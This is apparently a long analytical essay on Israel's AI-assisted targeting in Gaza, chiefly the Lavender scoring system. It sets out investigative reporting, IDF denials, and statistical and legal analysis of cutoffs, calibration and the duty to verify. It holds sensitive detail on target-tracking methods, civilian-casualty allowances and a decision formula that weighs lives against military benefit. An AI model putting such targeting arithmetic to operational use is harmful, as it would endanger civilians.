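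The Post's sources describe more review work, and more variation in how it was done. About 300 soldiers staffed the target operation around the clock early in the war, and many of the analysts had to vet recommendations from Lavender and the Gospel. A prediction from Lavender had needed support from two pieces of human-derived intelligence, but the military cut this to one at the start of the war, according to two people. A soldier said that in some cases poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Another person told the Post, "You start with Lavender, and then you do the intelligence work." This person thought halving the work was acceptable in a war, but said that sometimes "they cut all the work."

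The soldier also said that the military obtained real-time photographs of people in their homes, by a method he would not explain, and used facial recognition to match them with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. The matches seemed accurate to him. This step would guard against cases where someone else had the target's phone, but a face cannot show whether a person has left the group. Some soldiers worried that nobody was checking whether the people were still active members.

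Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite the Post's reporting when they say the account of reviews lasting seconds is likely incorrect. The Post's range of review times does start at three minutes, but the Post also reports that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male, the same check that B. said took him 20 seconds. The two investigations are easier to reconcile if practice varied with the unit, the week and the rank of the suspect. B. was describing junior suspects after the sweeping approval, and the Post's range covers two systems, one of which flags tunnels and buildings.

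The IDF's position has been firm, though its wording has changed. In its first response, in April 2024, it denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives, according to IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*. That denial is hard to reconcile with Colonel Yoav's lecture, unless he was describing a different tool. In a longer explanation, published in June 2024 and last updated in October 2026, the IDF calls Lavender a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence. Under its stated procedures, a trained analyst identifies each target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF also says that the database is not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack, and that its tools reduce errors by giving analysts better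 access to information the military already has.

Much of the IDF's statement describes what its regulations require, while the anonymous officers describe what they did, so both can be true. Approving a name after listening to a voice for 20 seconds, for example, would be consistent with the IDF's position that software never selects targets by itself. The two accounts do conflict, however, over whether officers were allowed to skip an independent examination. +972's sources say the military authorised them to do so, and the IDF says its rules never allow it.

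The later stages of approval protect a wrongly flagged person only if someone there checks again who he is. The Post's reporting gives reason to doubt that this happened reliably. Analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction, but the reports that reached senior commanders did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official said. Commanders therefore could not tell from the reports which names needed a second look.

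### From the list to the house

The military had to find a flagged person before it could strike. According to +972 Magazine, the surveillance systems could link almost everyone in Gaza to a family home, and several programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", tracked thousands of people at once. When a tracked person entered his house, the program alerted an officer, who marked the house for bombing. The sources said the military attacked suspects at home, where their families were usually present, mainly because the suspects were easiest to find there.

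The tracking programs in effect created another cutoff, because they sent alerts only about people whom someone had entered. In the first two weeks officers entered several thousand people: members of Hamas's elite Nukhba force, its anti-tank operatives and anyone who had crossed into Israel on 7 October. One source said that officers eventually entered everyone Lavender had marked, including some minors. Relatively low-ranking officers could add names. One recalled adding about 1,200 "totally of my own accord" on a day when the number of attacks had fallen, and said that in retrospect it seemed a serious decision. An officer could thus increase the number of people the military would attack without changing Lavender's threshold.

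A limit on bystander deaths then determined which of the located people the military could bomb. Two sources said the military allowed officers in the first weeks to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative Lavender had marked. It accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for a battalion or brigade commander on several occasions. B. said the limit for junior operatives fell from 15 to five after the first week, "which made it really difficult for us to attack," because a family at home was enough to rule out the strike. The military then raised the limit again.

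These numbers were high by the standards of earlier wars. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, told the Post that in 2014 the accepted ratio was one civilian for a high-level militant. Peter Gersten, an American general who helped run the air campaign against the Islamic State, said in 2021 that the US figure for a low-level commander was typically zero. He had needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15.

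The limits determined how many other people could be killed because of a wrong flag. When officers lowered the cutoff, they added people who were less likely to be militants, and each of them could be bombed together with up to 15 or 20 others. None of +972's sources describes a lower limit for people with lower ratings. They said the allowance applied to all suspected junior militants, regardless of rank, importance or age, and that cases were not weighed individually. The sources describe the rating as a measure of how likely someone is to be a militant at all, so a high-scoring person could be very junior and a low-scoring one could be a civilian. Rehak, in the interview, instead treats a lower score as the mark of a junior operative.

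Three sources said that the military used only unguided bombs against junior suspects, to save expensive bombs, and that these strikes usually destroyed the whole house.

Officers also used a threshold when estimating how many people were inside a building. A soldier told the Post that his unit had to estimate civilian casualties for a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The software estimated the number of people in a district from the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower, then divided it by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25 percent or less, the display turned green and the building could go to a commander for a decision. The formula did not account for dead batteries or children without phones. It also measured occupancy across the whole district, so a full house in a mostly empty neighbourhood could still be marked green.

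The IDF does not deny using numerical thresholds. According to *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026), it says they determined how senior an officer had to be to approve a strike, and that this officer still had to judge whether the expected harm was excessive. The same article describes a separate investigation, based on dozens of military records and more than 100 interviews, which found an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023. The order let mid-ranking officers authorise attacks on low-ranking fighters that put as many as 20 civilians at risk. This is compatible with either side's account, because the order would amount to a standing permission only if those officers approved nearly every case. Neither side has published figures on how many strikes officers turned down, so we can't tell whether they did.

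### Later evidence

In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reported figures from a different Israeli list, a classified database run by military intelligence. The database named 47,653 people whom the military considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Sources said it was based on documents captured from the groups, which the journalists could not verify. By May 2025 it listed 7,330 of these people as certainly dead and another 1,570 as probably dead.

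Gaza's Health Ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so the named militants made up roughly 17 percent of them. The sources thought the true number of militants killed was higher, because the database leaves out militants the military could not identify and people who fought without belonging to either group. The Health Ministry's total is probably too low as well. The IDF did not dispute the figures at first, but three weeks later it told the Guardian they were incorrect. It did not immediately explain the change.

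This ratio does not measure Lavender's error rate. The report does not mention Lavender, and the deaths include people killed in ground fighting and in strikes unrelated to the system. The ratio could be the same even if every target were correctly identified, because when a bomb kills one militant and five members of his family, 83 percent of the dead are civilians.

The database is more useful as a rough check on the size of Lavender's list. If the military's count is right, the two armed wings had 47,653 members, about 2 percent of Gaza's pre-war population and somewhat more than the 37,000 people Lavender flagged at its peak. The length of Lavender's list therefore doesn't prove that it was full of civilians. The important figure is the number of people who were on both lists. Someone with both lists could count them, but the journalists had received only the totals, without the names.

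The investigation also suggests that checks made after a strike can be unreliable. An earlier military estimate of 17,000 militants killed rested largely on field commanders' reports, without a list of names. An intelligence source who had accompanied ground forces said that people "are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death." If the military had judged Lavender's accuracy by such reports, many wrong flags would have been counted as correct.

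New testimony about Lavender came in September 2026 in *NAZA* (the Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage), a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor featuring 24 unidentified Israeli soldiers and intelligence staff. One of them says that Lavender identified 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers as belonging to Hamas members, with a 15 percent margin of error, and that it "certainly" recommended targeting thousands of people who did not belong to the group. The Times of Israel's *NAZA's claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* notes that Abraham's earlier reporting gave 10 percent. The figures need not conflict, because one person can have several phones and a lower cutoff would be expected to produce both a longer list and a larger share of errors. But the new figure has no date or definition of error, so it can't confirm the old one.

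The film has more about the home-tracking tool, "Where's Daddy?". According to WBOI's review, *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026), the film presents it as a technology that uses children's words to confirm that their father is at home. One interviewee recalls a night of strikes on several Hamas company commanders. He says the strikes killed their families, but the commanders survived because they were out fighting.

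The Times of Israel criticises the film's sourcing. The film rarely makes clear what job a speaker held, so viewers often cannot tell whether a claim comes from one person or several, and the subtitles sometimes add words the speaker did not use. The filmmakers did not ask the IDF for comment before release. According to *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted*, they say they checked testimony against classified documents and interviewed more than 100 people familiar with the systems. Only one interviewee, who is anonymous, describes Lavender's error rate, although the newspaper infers from the answers that one of the speakers helped develop the system.

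The IDF answered on 1 October 2026 in seven points, which *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reproduced. The IDF repeated that Lavender is a database to assist analysts and that AI has never independently selected targets. It also denied that binding directives had ever automatically authorised putting a fixed number of civilians at risk, such as 20 for a junior operative. It argued that the interviewees mostly knew the early, intelligence stage of the process and were guessing about the rest. The filmmakers reply that some of their sources took part in final authorisations.

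An intelligence officer may well not know why a commander approved or rejected a strike. But that objection is weaker for claims about the rating, the cutoff and the check on each name, because these all belong to the intelligence stage, where these witnesses say they worked.

The IDF also said that its assessments after strikes had led to reviews of hundreds of incidents. In its seven points, it did not give an error rate for Lavender or say how many of the reviewed strikes began with a Lavender flag.

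## What a fixed cutoff hides

Once a person's score passes the cutoff, the target list shows only that it passed. A man who barely qualified looks the same on the list as one with the highest possible score, and a single accuracy figure, such as the 90 percent that +972 Magazine's sources gave for Lavender, covers both.

### Average and marginal precision

Suppose a military has flagged 20,000 people, of whom 95 percent are members of the armed group. Commanders want more targets, so an officer lowers the cutoff. This adds 10,000 names, of whom 60 percent are members.

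| | Flagged | Members | Non-members | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 20,000 | 19,000 | 1,000 | 95% |
| Added by the lower cutoff | 10,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 60% |
| Whole list | 30,000 | 25,000 | 5,000 | 83% |

The marginal precision, meaning the precision among only the 10,000 added people, is 60 percent, so four in ten of them are not members. The decision to extend the list concerns only these new names. Adding them makes the list half as long again but raises the number of wrong flags fivefold. A commander who sees only the average precision fall from 95 to 83 percent might consider that a modest loss for a longer list.

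Marginal precision is normally below average precision, because a useful score ranks the likeliest members highest and lowering the cutoff adds people who are less likely to be members. The 60 percent is also an average, taken across the added group. If precision falls evenly from 80 percent at the top of that group to 40 percent at the bottom, the last people added are more likely to be civilians than members.

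Analysts can measure marginal precision by checking a sample drawn only from the added names. A sample of the whole list would mix those names with the stronger matches and hide the difference between the two groups, unless someone had recorded each person's score.

### What one accuracy check can show

+972 Magazine's sources said the 90 percent figure came from a manual check of several hundred people. If 270 of 300 flags were correct, the 95 percent confidence interval from sampling error alone would be about 86 to 93 percent. For a list of 37,000 people, that means roughly 2,600 to 5,100 wrong flags. A sample four times as large would only halve the range.

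The interval covers only sampling error. It is valid only if staff chose the sample at random and judged each person correctly, and if the list stayed the same afterwards. Suppose the list held 20,000 names when staff checked it, and a lower cutoff later added 17,000 more at 60 percent precision. The list would then contain 2,000 wrong flags from the original names and 6,800 from the new ones. The total of 8,800 is far outside the range estimated from the check.

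A check also goes out of date when the definition of a member or the population changes. Accuracy can shift even without an obvious change. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, cites evidence that accuracy can differ on a new test set collected by nominally the same process. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, adds that an advertised success rate can be misleading when a system keeps learning from new data, because the rate changes as the system learns. An accuracy figure should therefore come with a date, a cutoff and a definition of a member. For Lavender's 90 percent figure, only the approximate date is public.

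### What a rating of 80 means

Published accounts differ on what Lavender's ratings measured. An article from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point, describes the 1-to-100 score as a probability of affiliation. Rehak, in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, describes it as a statistical likeness to known militants, converted to a 100-point scale. If Rehak is right, 80 percent of the people rated 80 could be militants, or 20 percent could be.

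A score that is well calibrated for one population can be wrong for another. Suppose that analysts calibrate a score in a population where half the people are members, so that a score of 80 percent corresponds to odds of 4:1. The military then uses the same score in a city where one person in ten is a member. The evidence behind each score is as strong as before, but the starting odds have fallen from 1:1 to 1:9. The correct odds for a score of 80 percent are now 4:9, or a probability of about 31 percent.

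*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) shows how badly probability scores can fail in medicine when models are applied to a new population. Eniolade trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease using the records of 400 patients at an Indian hospital, 62.5 percent of whom had the disease. All five ranked the test patients perfectly, and after recalibration their probabilities were off by about two percentage points or less on average. When Eniolade applied them to 97 patients in Boston, 23.7 percent of whom had the disease, the average error rose to between 68 and 76 points and the rankings were close to chance.

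This was a small and unusually harsh test. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing from the Boston records, so the lower disease rate was not the only cause. But a military that moves a model to another region may also lack some of the model's data sources, and the original test results would not reveal the problem.

Engineers can recalibrate a model by rescaling its scores, but the correction is fitted to particular data and may not work on different data. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) describes image classifiers that had learned broad categories from only some of their subtypes, much as a model might learn "militant" from the members of certain units. On the dataset where recalibration helped most, the average error after recalibration was 1.4 percentage points for familiar subtypes and 8.3 for new ones. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that classify images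 of the Earth's surface, recalibration on clear images did not help with heavily clouded ones, and one model's error went from 40.0 to 40.3 points. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that when images changed severely, recalibration could leave a model worse calibrated than before.

All three studies are about images, so their numbers don't apply to scores for people. But rescaling those scores, too, can only correct errors that appear in the data engineers have.

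### Rich and thin evidence

Two people can have the same score based on very different amounts of evidence. Suppose an agency has investigated 1,000 people with one pattern of phone use and found that 800 were members. It has investigated only five people with a rarer pattern, and four were members. The simplest estimate for either pattern is 80 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 77 to 82 percent for the common pattern and from under 40 to over 95 percent for the rare one.

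If an officer had to decide about one person without learning anything more, only the best estimate of the probability would matter. For the rare pattern, that estimate should be below 80 percent if most people in the population are civilians, because five cases are too few to outweigh a low base rate. In practice the width of the range also matters, because a few more investigations could change the estimate for the rare pattern a lot. Further investigation is therefore more useful for the rare pattern than for the common one.

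An error in an estimate based on little data also affects many people at once. An officer might flag 500 people with the rare pattern and expect 100 of them to be civilians. If only 40 percent are actually members, 300 are civilians.

Eniolade makes the same point about patients, arguing that a predicted risk of 78 percent calls for a different response when the uncertainty around it is narrow than when it is wide. A yes-or-no flag omits both the percentage and the uncertainty. Eniolade's paper cites a review which found that fewer than 4 percent of machine-learning studies in healthcare explicitly addressed such uncertainty.

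### When war changes behaviour

A model's weights reflect how people behaved when the agency collected its data. Suppose that in peacetime 20 percent of members replace their phones in a given month but only 0.5 percent of civilians do. Members are then 40 times as likely to replace their phones, so the model learns to treat a new phone as strong evidence of membership. If war breaks out and the monthly rates rise to 60 percent for members and 30 percent for civilians, members are only twice as likely to replace their phones.

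A model with the old weights still multiplies the odds of membership by 40 when a man changes phones. If his other data put his probability of membership at 10 percent, a new phone raises his score to 82 percent, when the correct figure is 18 percent. A cutoff of 80 percent would flag him, along with many others who had lost a phone while fleeing. These numbers are invented, but Sariel's book does list repeated changes of phone as suspicious.

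Statisticians can correct for some changes of this kind. As *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) explains, analysts can reweight old examples to match a new population if people with the same characteristics are as likely to be members as before, and if the old data included people like the new ones. The invented war breaks the first condition, because a new phone no longer indicates the same chance of membership. Other corrections deal with a change in the share of members, but they assume that members and civilians each behave as they used to, which is also false here.

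The best protection is fresh evidence about who the flagged people turned out to be. RUSI argues that militaries should feed findings from post-strike assessments back into their models, which could otherwise get worse as conditions change. It notes a +972 Magazine report that the Israeli military had stopped making damage assessments for strikes on junior militants. If so, the military stopped collecting this evidence for the people it had known least about.

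### Errors that an accuracy test can miss

An accuracy test compares a model's flags with labels assigned by people. If the model flags 1,000 people and the agency has labeled 900 of them as members, the test shows 90 percent precision. But if one in five of those 900 is a civilian, such as a ministry employee whom the agency counts as an operative, only 720 of the flags are correct and the true precision is 72 percent.

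Improving the model would not reveal the bad labels. If it matched the labels perfectly, measured precision would rise to 100 percent, but with the same share of bad labels, true precision would be 80 percent. The 200 civilians on the list would all count as successes. The only way to find these errors is to check a sample of the labels against independent evidence of what each person does.

Human Rights Watch says that in the West Bank the Israeli military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as terrorist groups and detained people merely for belonging to them. It does not claim that Lavender's training data was labelled using those definitions of terrorism, but warns that similarly broad ones would increase the chance of attacks on civilians.

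Errors can also be concentrated in one group. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 flagged people are rescue workers and that 45 of those 50 flags are wrong, while 895 of the other 950 flags are correct. Overall precision is still 90 percent, but it is 94 percent for everyone else and only 10 percent for rescue workers. If the city has 500 civilian rescue workers and 50,000 other civilians, the system wrongly flags about one rescue worker in 11 and one other civilian in 900.

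A random sample of 300 from this list would include about 15 rescue workers, and 13 or 14 of those flags would be wrong. Anyone who sorted the errors by occupation would easily see the pattern, but a single overall percentage hides it. Viveros Álvarez warns that poorly chosen training data could lead a system to single out an ethnic group, or to treat all civilian men as combatants.

### The costs behind a cutoff

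A choice of cutoff implies a judgement about how bad a wrong strike is. Let *p* be the probability that a person is a member, *B* the benefit of striking a member and *C* the cost of striking someone who is not, each compared with not striking. Leaving bystanders aside for now, the expected benefit of a strike is *pB* and its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. The benefit is greater when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

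If *C* is nine times *B*, the right-hand side is nine tenths. A 90 percent cutoff implies that a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a correct one is good. The ratio is 19 for a 95 percent cutoff, 4 for 80 percent, and 1.5 for 60 percent. An officer who lowers the cutoff from 90 to 60 percent because the list has run short is acting as if a wrong strike had become one sixth as serious as before, relative to the benefit of a correct one.

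According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), a paper on when ranking systems should hold back, Chow worked out in 1970 how to set the confidence threshold below which a classifier should decline to answer, given explicit penalties for errors and for declining.

The rule applies to each person's probability, so a military cannot apply it to the average of a list. If *C* is four times *B*, a strike needs a probability above 80 percent. The list of 30,000 in the first example averages 83 percent, but the 10,000 people the lower cutoff added average 60 percent and fail as a group. The rule also needs a calibrated probability, so putting an uncalibrated rating of 90 into the formula gives a meaningless answer.

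The rule requires a higher cutoff for junior targets than for commanders. Suppose that 90 percent is the right cutoff for a commander, which makes *C* 9 times the benefit, and that killing a junior member brings a third of that benefit. A wrong strike is just as bad in both cases, so *C* is 27 times the benefit for the junior member, and the cutoff should rise to about 96 percent. One of +972 Magazine's sources argued that junior militants were not worth an intelligence officer's time. Under the rule, a military that lacks the time to investigate a junior suspect should usually leave him off the list, because the smaller benefit justifies less risk of error.

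The formula does not determine the values of *B* and *C*. It also assumes that someone may weigh a military gain against a civilian's life on a single scale, which many people reject. This section uses it to show what a given cutoff implies for anyone who does weigh them that way.

### Bystanders

The precision of a target list describes only the people on it. Suppose 90 percent of the targets are members, and each strike kills its target and 10 bystanders, none of them members. A hundred strikes kill 90 members, 10 people the military wrongly identified as members, and 1,000 bystanders. Members are 90 of the 1,100 dead, or about 8 percent.

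Even if the military identified all 100 targets correctly, the share of members among the dead would barely change, at about 9 percent. If precision stayed at 90 percent but each strike killed only one bystander, members would make up 45 percent of the dead. When strikes kill many bystanders, the choice of weapon, place and time affects the overall toll far more than the accuracy of the score does.

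The figure of ten is only an illustration. Rehak calculates that Lavender's reported settings meant at least 1,500 to 10,000 civilian deaths for every 100 targets, but this assumes that every strike reached the reported limit on bystander deaths. The public sources do not give the average number of bystanders killed per strike.

Bystanders also change the decision rule. If a strike is expected to kill *k* of them and each death has a cost *D*, the condition becomes

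*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C* + *kD*.

Suppose a military uses a 90 percent cutoff, so that *C* is nine times *B*, and considers a bystander's death as bad as the death of a wrongly identified person. If a strike is expected to kill one bystander, that harm is nine times the strike's greatest possible benefit, so the strike would not be justified even if the target were certain to be a member.

The same formula can be applied to the limits reported by +972 Magazine. One example is a strike on a suspected junior operative who is 90 percent likely to be a member, with 15 expected bystander deaths, the lower of the two early limits that sources gave. Even if the harm of striking the wrong man counted as zero, the strike would be worthwhile only if each bystander's life counted for less than 6 percent of the benefit of killing an operative. The IDF denies that any binding directive automatically authorised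 such numbers.

### The case for a fixed cutoff

There is a good statistical argument for using a cutoff. Suppose an officer lists a man with a 70 percent probability of membership and leaves off another with 85 percent. Swapping the two keeps the list the same length and raises the expected number of members on it. Repeating such swaps produces a list of everyone above a certain probability and nobody below it. No other rule based on the same probabilities can be expected to find more members with a list of the same length.

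The argument for a single cutoff assumes that the scores rank people correctly and that the benefits and harms of a strike are the same for everyone. Those benefits and harms differ between a commander and a recruit, and between a man alone in a car and a man at home with his children. A single cutoff is therefore not the best rule, even with perfect scores.

A cutoff is also consistent. Two analysts may disagree about the same file, and one analyst may judge it differently after a bad night. A fixed rule removes that variation from individual decisions, which is why the officer called B. preferred Lavender to grieving soldiers. But this works only if the rule stays fixed, and by B.'s own account it did not. Pressure and anger could still influence who was attacked through decisions about where to set the cutoff, each of which affects thousands of people.

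Prejudice can enter in a similar way. An analyst who distrusts everyone from a certain neighbourhood will misjudge the files he handles. If engineers train a model on his judgements, it can consistently repeat his mistakes across the whole population. A fair test could show whether the model is still better than the analysts it replaces, by giving both the same files and checking the results against independent evidence. +972 Magazine's sources do not describe such a test, so B.'s preference for the machine remains untested.

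The strongest practical argument for a fixed cutoff is that it makes decisions easier to audit. An investigator cannot reconstruct an officer's hunch, but can check how many of the people who scored between 80 and 85 turned out to be civilians, and whether the military should have excluded them. For this, the military has to keep each person's score, the cutoff that day and the model version, not just a list of names, and then find out who the people were.

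RUSI argues that a high threshold in an accurate system would reduce civilian deaths from misidentification, while a low threshold could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate. It also says other intelligence should corroborate an identification unless the certainty is close to 100 percent, and preferably even then.

A cutoff is much easier to defend when it only selects people for investigation. If checking a name takes an analyst one hour and finding a member is worth 20 hours of work, a probability above 5 percent justifies the check. A mistake still intrudes on an innocent person's privacy, but the analyst can correct it by closing the file.

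### Software that can decline to answer

With a simple cutoff, the software produces a yes or no for everyone. Researchers have developed methods that let it indicate uncertainty, some with mathematical guarantees.

| Technique | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Abstaining classifier with risk control | The error rate among the cases it answers stays below a chosen limit, with high probability | New cases come from the same population as the test cases |
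| Conformal prediction | The set of answers it gives contains the true one at least, say, 90 percent of the time, on average | Old and new cases are exchangeable: shuffling them together would make no statistical difference |
| Conformal risk control | The average of a chosen measure of harm stays below a limit | Exchangeability, and a bounded measure that moves in only one direction as the setting changes |

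An abstaining classifier, also called a selective classifier, gives an answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. In targeting, it could return "member", "non-member" or "don't know". Ideally, it would decline exactly the cases it would have got wrong. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) traces the gap between real systems and this ideal to several causes, including truly ambiguous cases, models that are too simple, confidence scores that rank cases in the wrong order, and small test samples.

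In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments with image classifiers, the most common form of recalibration barely changed the order of the cases, so, as Pollanen's proof would suggest, it hardly improved the choice of which to decline. Combining five separately trained networks worked best, since the combination could reorder the cases. But as the researchers distorted the images more heavily, the classifiers' high-confidence answers became less reliable, and they describe such classifiers as "over-confidently wrong". A test on cancer images from a different hospital system also widened the gap.

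An abstaining classifier would probably help people whose data are mixed or sparse. It would do little for a man who uses a militant's old phone, because his data may look exactly like a militant's. Rabanser and Papernot also count all errors equally in their analysis, leaving unequal weights to future work. In targeting, some errors do far more harm than others.

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one. Analysts take cases with known answers, measure how poorly the correct answer fits the model's prediction in each, and find the level of misfit that 90 percent of the correct answers do not exceed. For a new person, the software returns every answer whose misfit is at or below that level, which may be "member", "non-member", both or neither. If the old and new cases are exchangeable, the set will contain the correct answer at least 90 percent of the time.

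That guarantee is weaker than it sounds when members are rare. In a population of a million with 10,000 members, it allows 100,000 wrong answers. Software that labeled everyone a non-member would easily meet it, with 10,000 wrong answers. Software that missed every member and flagged 50,000 civilians would also meet it, with 60,000 wrong answers.

Analysts could calibrate members and non-members separately to limit both the miss rate and the false alarm rate to 10 percent. But a 10 percent false alarm rate would still flag 99,000 of 990,000 civilians, and neither limit guarantees the precision of the list. Both limits are also averages, and *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) cautions that a guarantee for an average does not extend to each group within it. Rescue workers could therefore be wrongly flagged at a rate far above 10 percent.

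Conformal risk control comes closer to what a military would need. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) explains that it can limit the average of many kinds of loss, so analysts could choose one that penalises wrong flags heavily. But it limits only the average loss and still depends on exchangeability.

War is likely to break that assumption. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that changing only the share of each class in the test data broke the guarantee. The paper recommends reweighting the calibration cases to match the new shares when those shares are known. An intelligence agency using positive-unlabelled learning does not know how many members there are, so it cannot be sure of the right weights. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025)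 points out that the guarantee also fails when a group that is harder to classify becomes a larger part of the population.

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, used the COVID-19 pandemic as a natural test. Lee trained models for eight supply-chain tasks on data from before February 2020, calibrated them on data from the first months of the pandemic and tested them on later data. The models gave sets of possible answers that were meant to contain the right one 90 percent of the time. On the later data, the sets contained it 99.9 percent of the time for one task and only 12 percent for another. In the worst cases, the sets became narrower, which made the output look more certain even though it was wrong more often.

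Standard tests for changes in the data did not help to tell these cases apart, because they raised an alarm for all eight tasks, including the one that was unaffected. The worst failures were all in models that relied heavily on a single feature, though some models of that kind held up well. An adaptive method brought the share of correct sets back up, but for one task it did so by listing 74 to 89 percent of the 459 possible answers. With only two possible answers, this would be like returning "member or non-member" for most people. The adaptive method also needs the true answer after each prediction, which a military may never learn about a man it has killed.

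*Learning When to Stop* (2026) states that if the new data can differ from the old in any way at all, a guarantee requires either making assumptions about how they differ or being willing to withhold some decisions. Some recent methods test whether a new population as a whole is too different from the old one and, if so, reject all of it. A military using such a method would have to stop using the scores when a war suddenly changes how everyone behaves, which is also when commanders are likely to ask for more targets.

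## How much certainty the law of war requires

The law of war defines whom a military may attack, requires the attacker to check that a target fits the definition, and protects people whose status remains in doubt. It sets no numerical cutoff for certainty, and states and scholars disagree about how much doubt is enough to protect someone.

### Whom a military may attack

Under the principle of distinction, the parties to a conflict may aim attacks only at military targets, never at civilians. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) defines civilians as everyone who belongs neither to a state's armed forces nor to an organised armed group. A military may attack members of enemy armed forces at any time, even when they are asleep. The main exceptions are medical and religious staff, and people who have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight.

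A military may attack civilians only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), an act counts as direct participation if it meets three conditions. It must be likely to cause military harm, or to cause death, injury or destruction among protected people and property. The harm must follow directly from the act, and the act must be designed to help one side against the other. The test can be hard to apply. Schmitt and Schauss give the example of someone digging a hole beside a road, who may or may not be planting a bomb. Lawyers also dispute when participation begins and ends.

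The ICRC's view is that a member of an armed group may be attacked at any time only if he has a "continuous combat function", meaning that his lasting role in the group is to take a direct part in hostilities. Schmitt and Schauss, like many other commentators and some states, hold that any member is a lawful target whatever his role.

| Person | If any member is a target | If a combat function is required |
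|---|---|---|
| Fighter in a rocket squad | At any time | At any time |
| Cook who belongs to the armed wing | At any time | Only while taking a direct part in hostilities |
| Clerk in a ministry that the group runs | Only while taking a direct part | Only while taking a direct part |
| Former fighter who has left the group | Only while taking a direct part | Only while taking a direct part |
| Neighbour who once plants a roadside bomb | Only while taking a direct part | Only while taking a direct part |

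All five are "affiliated" with the group in some sense, so a model could give them all high scores. But the clerk and the former fighter are civilians under either view. A score can be well calibrated for affiliation and still be a poor guide to whether a strike is lawful, especially if the people who trained the model counted ministry employees as operatives, as Lavender's trainers reportedly did.

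### Doubt and the duty to verify

Many of the modern targeting rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 50(1), if there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian." Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. Article 57 also requires them to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective.

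Article 57 governs how much an attacker must do to verify a target, and Article 50 governs what follows if doubt remains. A commander who had no feasible way to check further has complied with the duty to verify, but the remaining doubt can still rule out the attack.

Read literally, Article 50 would forbid an attack on anyone whose status was in the slightest doubt. Schmitt and Schauss reject that reading because it contradicts how states have long fought. They also note that the conference that drafted the treaty rejected amendments that would have strengthened the presumption of civilian status, including one that would have protected a person until he was about to commit a hostile act. But they accept that enough doubt rules out an attack, and that neither the treaty nor the ICRC's commentary on it specifies how much.

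The drafters of Article 50 also changed "presumed" to "considered". Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at the US Military Academy, explain why in *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* (Articles of War, 2023). Several delegates wanted a rule that a soldier could easily understand, and the drafters wanted to avoid confusion with a separate presumption about prisoners of war, which a tribunal can later overturn. Nasu and Watts conclude that Article 50 requires soldiers to act honestly on the information they have, without guessing, and does not impose a courtroom's burden of proof.

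In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) divides verification into gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether the target is legally open to attack, and establishing which particular person or object the attack will hit. Sari argues that the military must verify the actual person it is about to attack, so the duty continues until someone has identified that person. Sari writes about autonomous weapons, but the same reasoning applies to a list of names. Showing that 90 percent of the people on a list are members does not complete the verification of any of them.

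More than 170 states have ratified Additional Protocol I, but the United States and Israel have not. The treaty covers only international armed conflicts, and the treaty rules for wars against armed groups within a state contain no rule of doubt. Customary law binds states outside these treaties. It arises when states consistently follow a practice because they believe the law requires it.

The principle of distinction is part of customary law. So is the duty to verify, according to Sari and the ICRC's study of custom. The customary status of the rule of doubt is less certain. Nasu and Watts call it unsettled, and the ICRC's study supports the rule in commentary but does not list it separately. A legal complaint about an American or Israeli strike therefore has a stronger legal basis if it concerns a skipped check than if it concerns doubt that remained after the checks.

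### The standards on offer

States that accept the rule of doubt have qualified it in different ways. Britain applies it only in cases of "substantial doubt", a reading it recorded when it ratified the treaty. Australia and Denmark describe it as giving people the benefit of the doubt. According to Nasu and Watts, under Norway's military manual the amount of doubt that protects a person depends on how important the attack is and what would happen if it were not carried out.

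US forces have often used a standard of "reasonable certainty". The rules of engagement for ground troops in the 2003 invasion of Iraq required positive identification of a target, defined as reasonable certainty that it was a legitimate military target. The standard rules out guesses, but two careful officers could disagree about whether the evidence in a given file meets it.

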